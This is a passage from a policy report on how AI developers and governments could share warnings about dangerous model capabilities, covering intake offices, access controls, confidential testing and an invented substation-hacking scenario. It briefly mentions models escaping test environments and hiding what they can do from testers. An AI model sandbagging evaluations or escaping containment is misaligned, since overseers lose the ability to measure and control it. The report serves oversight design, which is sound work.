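A warning can be useful without explaining what a model can do. The table lists the suggested minimum content for each message and the related details that the sender could keep secret.

| Include | How it helps the recipient | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| When the activity began and whether it is continuing | Staff can search the right period in their own records | How the developer detected it |
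| The internet addresses or accounts the agents used | Staff can recognise and block them | The model's name and test results |
| The systems known to be affected | Operators can disconnect or check them | The method of entry, unless they need it to close the gap |
| Whether the sender's government ordered the activity | Leaders have less reason to retaliate | The intelligence behind the statement |
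| What the developer has done to stop it | Staff can check whether the activity ends | The design of the developer's safeguards |
| A contact and the time of the next message | Officials can ask questions without waiting for a summit | Other incidents that don't affect the recipient |

Such a message still reveals that somebody's model got into the system, but the victim could often learn this from its own records, so the sender gives away little. The choice is harder if the agents used a flaw nobody else knew about, because describing the flaw would help the victim repair it but also give a rival a new way to attack others. The sender could ask the software's maintainer to issue a patch first, provided the victim could safely disconnect the system in the meantime.

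The denial is the hardest part to believe, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same one. The recipient can at least check whether the listed addresses appear in its records and whether the activity stopped when the sender said it did. If a government were caught lying, others would also put little trust in its next warning, which might be about a real accident.

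## What a secure sharing arrangement would have to include

A warning does no good if nobody reads it, or if the person who receives it is not allowed to show it to the engineer who could act on it. Governments and companies therefore need staff, rules and equipment in place before an emergency. The table lists 14 parts of such an arrangement, with the failure each prevents and what it costs.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Cost |
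|---|---|---|
| A named recipient with a deputy | A report waits unread, as OpenAI's email about Medicare did for almost 36 hours | Somebody must be available at all hours |
| A common report format | A report lacks the one fact that the reader needs | Unusual events fit the form badly |
| Verified intake | An impostor tricks operators into shutting something down | Each check takes time, and anonymous sources may give up |
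| Triage by competent staff | An urgent report waits behind trivial ones | Specialists are scarce and expensive |
| Sensitivity tiers | Officials share everything or nothing | Cautious senders choose too strict a tier |
| Access by role | One disloyal official can read every report | Analysts may miss links between reports |
| Logs of who read what | Nobody can trace a leak | Somebody has to review the logs and protect them |
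| Use limits | A developer stays silent for fear of an unrelated penalty | Some misconduct goes unpunished |
| Rules for onward sharing | A recipient passes on too much, or doesn't dare to pass on anything | The parties must negotiate before they know what they will share |
| Deadlines | Each office waits until it has all the facts | Early reports contain mistakes |
| Feedback to the reporter | Companies stop reporting because nothing seems to happen | Replies take staff time and may reveal intelligence |
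| Retention limits | One break-in exposes years of old reports | Investigators lose evidence |
| Outside audit | The office hides its own failures | More people see the secrets |
| Regular exercises | The plan fails the first time anyone needs it | Staff lose time for real reports |

### Taking in a report

The most detailed published plan for an intake office is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues. A dual-use capability is one that could help attackers or defenders, such as the ability to find flaws in software. A developer's report would identify the model, state how sensitive the report is, and list the tests for dangerous capabilities and their results. It would also describe the safeguards, the response plan and the computing power used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could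 use to build a competing system.

This form is too long for a first warning, because a full account of the tests could take days to write. A developer could send half a page immediately and the rest later. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 leaders and experts, also puts speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. The form will also go out of date. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) would have it reviewed at least once a year and allow emergency changes when a new kind of danger appears.

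O'Brien and colleagues suggest speeding up verification by giving known reporters, such as developers and established testers, an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. Outside researchers would wait longer, even though they may have found something the company missed, and they might publish it if nobody replied. The office therefore also needs staff to answer reports from people it doesn't know.

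The triage method would be adapted from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CISA uses for software flaws. Staff consider factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much harm would follow, then choose an action such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act" instead of scoring the flaw out of ten. This makes the next step clear, but staff still have to agree on what the categories mean. One official might take "high" danger to mean about ten deaths, and another 1,000.

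O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The annual budget is small for a government, but it is four-fifths of CAISSI's annual allocation. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week would take about five of the 15 people, allowing for holidays and illness, so the deputy would probably have to be on call at home.

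Near misses could overwhelm an office of this size. If developers reported 10,000 a year, each of the 15 staff would have about three to read every working day, on top of the urgent reports. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the argument that every incident should be reported because harms that look trivial separately may be serious together. Developers could send near misses in a monthly batch, which analysts could search for patterns without treating each as an emergency.

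Urgent reports need a faster channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. CRITIC messages take precedence over all others, and according to a declassified CIA report, the system cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. CRITIC is an encouraging precedent for warnings inside government, but a similar channel to power companies would be harder to build because most of their staff have no security clearance.

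### Controlling what happens next

A contract could set some of the rules before Congress passes a law. The Department of Homeland Security already uses information sharing and access agreements, which O'Brien and colleagues would adapt for AI. The developer would promise accurate and complete information. Agencies would promise to use it only for the agreed purposes, keep it from the developer's competitors and immediately report any breach of the terms. But a contract can't override a court order or an agency's legal duties, so it couldn't replace the legal shields that companies want.

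Software can enforce some of these promises. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that a data portal could eventually control who sees each piece of information and how they may use it. This would be more reliable than asking officials to remember the rules, though it couldn't stop someone from describing a report over the phone.

Strict access by role has a serious drawback. Mehta wants the office to notice when the same kind of jailbreak works against two or more companies' models, or when several companies' models become dangerous at about the same time. Neither a single developer nor an official who may read only one developer's reports can see these patterns, so a few analysts need to read everything. Logs matter most for these analysts because they are the people a foreign spy would most like to recruit.

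Audits have to cover the government as well as the companies. Mehta warns that officials could use a safety channel to monitor companies' capabilities, force them to help intelligence services or punish those that lose political favour. His remedies include penalties for misusing reports, an oversight board with members from companies and civil society, and public reports on who has accessed the data. He also wants the law to expire unless legislators renew it, which would make them reconsider the system regularly. However, the repeated lapses of the 2015 cyber information-sharing law show that a useful protection can expire because of an unrelated dispute.

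An auditor should look for evidence that people use the channel, because a web page could be enough to show that one exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses national arrangements, checks separately whether an official channel exists and whether authorities have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024.

Exercises can test the arrangement before a real emergency. Mehta proposes staging events such as an insider stealing from a developer, then measuring how long triage takes, how long the intruder stays undetected and whether defenders adopt the recommended fixes. Some exercises should start at night while the named recipient is on holiday, because that is when the lack of a deputy would matter.

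### Where the published designs disagree

The published designs differ mainly over who should receive reports and what should trigger them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information among government bodies, other developers and independent experts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares four ways of getting developers to protect their models. Reporting is only one element of these approaches, but the choice of approach affects who hears about an incident.

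| Design | Recipient | Trigger | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | The UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence | Set stages in developing a model that exceeds some level of computing power or generality | No |
| Kolt and colleagues | Several government bodies, developers that also report, and independent experts | Undecided between a date and a level of capability or risk | Could be either |
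| O'Brien and colleagues | One government coordinator, with a non-governmental body as a fallback | Evidence of a dual-use capability | Preferably |
| RAND, government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An incident, plus a risk report every quarter | Yes |
| RAND, approval for federal use | An extension of the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies | An incident | For developers that seek approval |
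| RAND, industry certification | An industry consortium | An incident | For developers that join |
| RAND, voluntary collaboration | Agencies and companies that choose to cooperate | Whatever they agree | No |
| Gekker and colleagues | An AI-ISAC or similar body | Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and threats | Possibly as a condition of membership |

O'Brien and colleagues want one recipient for reports because somebody who discovers a danger may not know whom to tell, and because companies would need to build only one main relationship. Kolt and colleagues think a cyber agency might be the best recipient for cyber findings and a biosecurity agency for biological ones. Sending reports directly to these agencies would save a handover, but if one model had both cyber and biological abilities, neither agency would see the whole danger. A single intake office can avoid this by passing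 reports to specialist groups, as O'Brien and colleagues propose.

Industry hubs and reciprocal schemes leave some developers out. Kolt and colleagues would give safety information only to developers that contribute some, which discourages the free-riding that may have weakened the government's cyber exchange. However, a developer that contributes nothing may have a flaw in its model that others have reported, and its users would suffer if nobody warned it. Warning every developer about urgent dangers would protect those users without removing much of the incentive to contribute. The RAND model based on federal approval would also leave out developers that don't want to sell to the government.

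Choosing an American office to receive reports has become harder since 2024. O'Brien and colleagues listed four candidates: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the centre now called CAISI, CISA and an office in the Energy Department. The bureau had experience of receiving developers' reports, but since the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a developer would hesitate to send bad news to the office that enforces export controls. Mehta still suggests that the bureau could receive reports while CAISI evaluates them, though he calls this a hypothesis.

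The best available choice is probably to name CAISSI as the recipient, because it understands models, and to make CISA its deputy, responsible for warning the operators it knows. Both would need more money, CISA because it lacks staff and CAISSI because it is underfunded. CAISSI also lacks independence and would need legal protection from political interference, since O'Brien and colleagues rightly list impartiality among the coordinator's essential qualities.

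A sharing arrangement has to specify what triggers a report. If developers must report when they find evidence of a dangerous capability, the government gets the report when it most needs one. But this depends on the developer running the right test and recognising the result, and if no report arrives, officials can't tell whether there was nothing to report. A report due on a fixed date solves the second problem, because officials notice when it is missing, but a danger could appear the day after.

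A secure sharing arrangement should combine scheduled reports with reports triggered by changes in a model. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI, would require reports at regular intervals, after a set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed capability. By her account, OpenAI's safety framework in 2025 called for new tests each time effective computing power (which takes account of better training methods as well as more chips) doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 16-fold increase between two models would therefore lead to four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's. She also recommends setting the level that triggers a report well below the level at which development must stop, so that officials have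 time to prepare.

South Korean guidance for financial firms sets an even lower threshold for reporting. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a concern that an incident may occur is enough. This gives supervisors earlier warning, but firms may differ on what counts as a concern, and cautious firms could report very often.

The designs also differ in what information they cover. Kolt and colleagues would give governments details of architecture, data and training methods, which O'Brien and colleagues deliberately exclude. Officials might use such details to forecast what future models will do, but a hospital or a bank doesn't need them to defend itself. An office that mainly issues warnings should leave these details with the developer.

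### Testing without handing everything over

A government can sometimes learn what a model does without copying the model or the developer's records. The simplest way is to test the model on the developer's systems. Evaluators visit the company or connect to its servers, run their tests and take away only the findings.

Testing a model on the developer's own server protects the developer better than the government testing it. The developer can record the test questions, so the government can't safely use classified ones, and the developer might train its next model on the rest. The government also has to trust that the model on the server is the one the developer uses or plans to sell.

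Limited access also makes a test less informative. Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing in full if the tester can examine the model's weights and internal workings, but as 0.2 hours if the tester can only send it questions. He calls these numbers placeholders, but he is right to discount limited access, because a tester who sees only the model's answers may not notice that it is hiding what it can do.

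A secure enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. An evaluation would go as follows:

1. The developer and the government inspect the testing program and agree on what it may reveal, such as a single score.
2. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, which shows that the enclave is running that program.
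3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the government sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest.

Gekker and colleagues rank this kind of technology, known as confidential computing, as the fourth most important priority in AI security. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to extract secrets from it. The attestation also doesn't prove that the developer loaded the right model. The developer could publish a hash of the weights beforehand for the program to check, but someone would still have to confirm that the developer later sold the same model. Hacking tests are also difficult in practice, because a simulated company network may need dozens of machines, all of them inside the protected system.

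The third method is to run the analysis where the data is held. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). OpenMined's existing software lets a researcher send a program to an organisation that holds private data. The organisation reviews the program, runs it and returns only the approved result. If the work with CAISI takes the same approach, an official could ask how often a model had escaped its test environment and get an answer without reading the developer's records.

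Answers can still reveal more than the owner intended. If an official learns that six developers had 31 escapes in total, and then that five of them had 27, the official can work out that the sixth had four. The system can limit the number of questions or add small random errors to the answers, but both make the results less useful. The method also can't detect false records, so an auditor would occasionally need to see the originals.

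These methods can reduce how much a testing centre has to store, but they do little for warnings. A power company can't disconnect a vulnerable machine unless someone sends it a readable message identifying the make.

### Illustration (e): one finding, hour by hour

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer discovering during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The government and the developer use the model to find and repair flaws, so a hostile state that catches up a year later achieves little. The scenario omits most of the timing, which the following invented example supplies.

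At 9 a.m. on a Monday, testers see an unreleased model take control of a simulated electricity substation through an unknown flaw in a common make of controller. The model repeats the attack twice. The company restricts the model to the test team and starts the process below.

| Time after discovery | Recipient | What it receives | What the sender leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Triage office | Half a page with the make of controller, what the model did, who has access to it and a contact | Attack code, weights, training methods |
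| 3 hours | Controller's manufacturer | Exact details of the flaw, directly from the developer | The model's other test results |
| 5 hours | Security agency | The notice, marked "Act", and permission to examine the test records on the developer's computers | Weights |
| 10 hours | Power-grid operator | Written instructions to disconnect the controllers from the internet and look for listed signs of intrusion; by secure phone, the reason for the urgency | How the attack works, which company found it |
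| 24 hours | Allied cyber agency | The same instructions, and the fact that an AI model found the flaw | Attack code, intelligence sources |
| 72 hours | Developer | Whom the government has warned, and whether it needs more information | Which operators are vulnerable |
| 12 days | The public | A patch from the manufacturer and advice to install it | How the model found the flaw |
| 60 days | The public | A summary of the model's test results | Attack code |

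Between hours two and five, the duty officer calls the developer on a number already on file. Two specialists estimate how many operators use the controller and whether attackers could find the flaw without this model. The security agency then repeats the attack on a real controller in its laboratory. Intelligence colleagues also tell the agency that a foreign group is looking for controllers of this make. An official leaves this out of the written instructions because it is classified.

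The operator has one manager with a clearance. She hears about the foreign group, decides that the danger justifies the disruption, and has her engineers disconnect the controllers by hour 12, without needing to tell them why.

The ally waits 14 hours longer than the operator. Officials spend part of that time checking that their agreement with the developer allows them to share the finding, which they could have settled months earlier. The public waits longest because attackers would learn where to look from an announcement made before the patch. Any small power company that the agency doesn't know how to contact has to wait as long as the public.

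The triage office never holds the attack code. It logs everyone who opens the notice and deletes the notice after a year unless investigators still need it.

### The same finding without a cleared contact

Now suppose nobody at the power company has a clearance. The written instructions still arrive at hour 10. But the engineers use those controllers to restore electricity after faults, and a government official they have never met is telling them to disconnect the controllers without saying why. The manager asks how urgent it is. The agency needs permission from its intelligence colleagues to answer, and receives it the next day. The operator disconnects the controllers at hour 36 instead of hour 12.

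Suppose also that the foreign group has a 0.5% chance each hour of finding the flaw and breaking in. The operator's risk is then 1 − 0.995^12 = 5.8% in the original example and 1 − 0.995^36 = 16.5% without the cleared contact. If officials also hadn't prepared the unclassified instructions and needed another day to write and approve them, the risk would reach 26% by hour 60.

A security clearance can take months, so the government can't grant one during an emergency. It could agree with operators beforehand that a message marked with the highest urgency means "disconnect first and ask later". Operators would accept this only if they trusted the agency not to overuse the marking, and exercises are one way to earn that trust.

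A delay at the start of the process would do more damage because it would make every operator late. If the developer's lawyers feared an investigation and held the first notice for three days, even the operator with a cleared manager would not act until hour 84, when its risk would be 34%. A use limit that persuades the lawyers to release the notice therefore protects more people than a clearance at any one company.

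### Conflicts that no design removes

An attack could happen while an agency checks a report. In the example, the agency could have warned the operator at hour five, before confirming the flaw. Suppose it then thought the report had a 60% chance of being right, and that a successful attack would do 1,000 units of harm. If the report is right, the chance of an attack over five hours is about 2.5%, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.6 × 0.025 × 1,000 = 15. Warning immediately has a 40% chance of causing a needless shutdown. An immediate warning is therefore better if a shutdown would do less than 15 / 0.4 = 37.5 units of harm; otherwise, the agency should check first.

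An agency can make checking faster, but it will rarely know these numbers well. The calculation also leaves out the risk that operators will ignore a warning after earlier false alarms.

Warning more people protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a message, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. The agency can make a leak less harmful by sending instructions without an explanation, but an attacker who learns that 200 power companies have disconnected the same make of controller will still suspect a flaw in it. Keeping the list short makes a leak less likely but leaves small operators without the warning.

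The conflict between candour and enforcement may be the hardest to settle. India has chosen candour for its national AI incident database, so reporting carries no threat of a penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no other country in its sample that deliberately left out consequences. Removing the threat of penalties gives companies less reason to hide incidents, but also less reason to prevent them. A use limit with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing is a compromise, though a company unsure whether an exception covers its conduct may still not report an incident.

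Mehta points out that a hostile future government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily, along with all its records. Deleting reports protects companies more reliably than limiting their use, because legislators can repeal a limit. However, deletion also removes the evidence if it later turns out that a company lied in its report.
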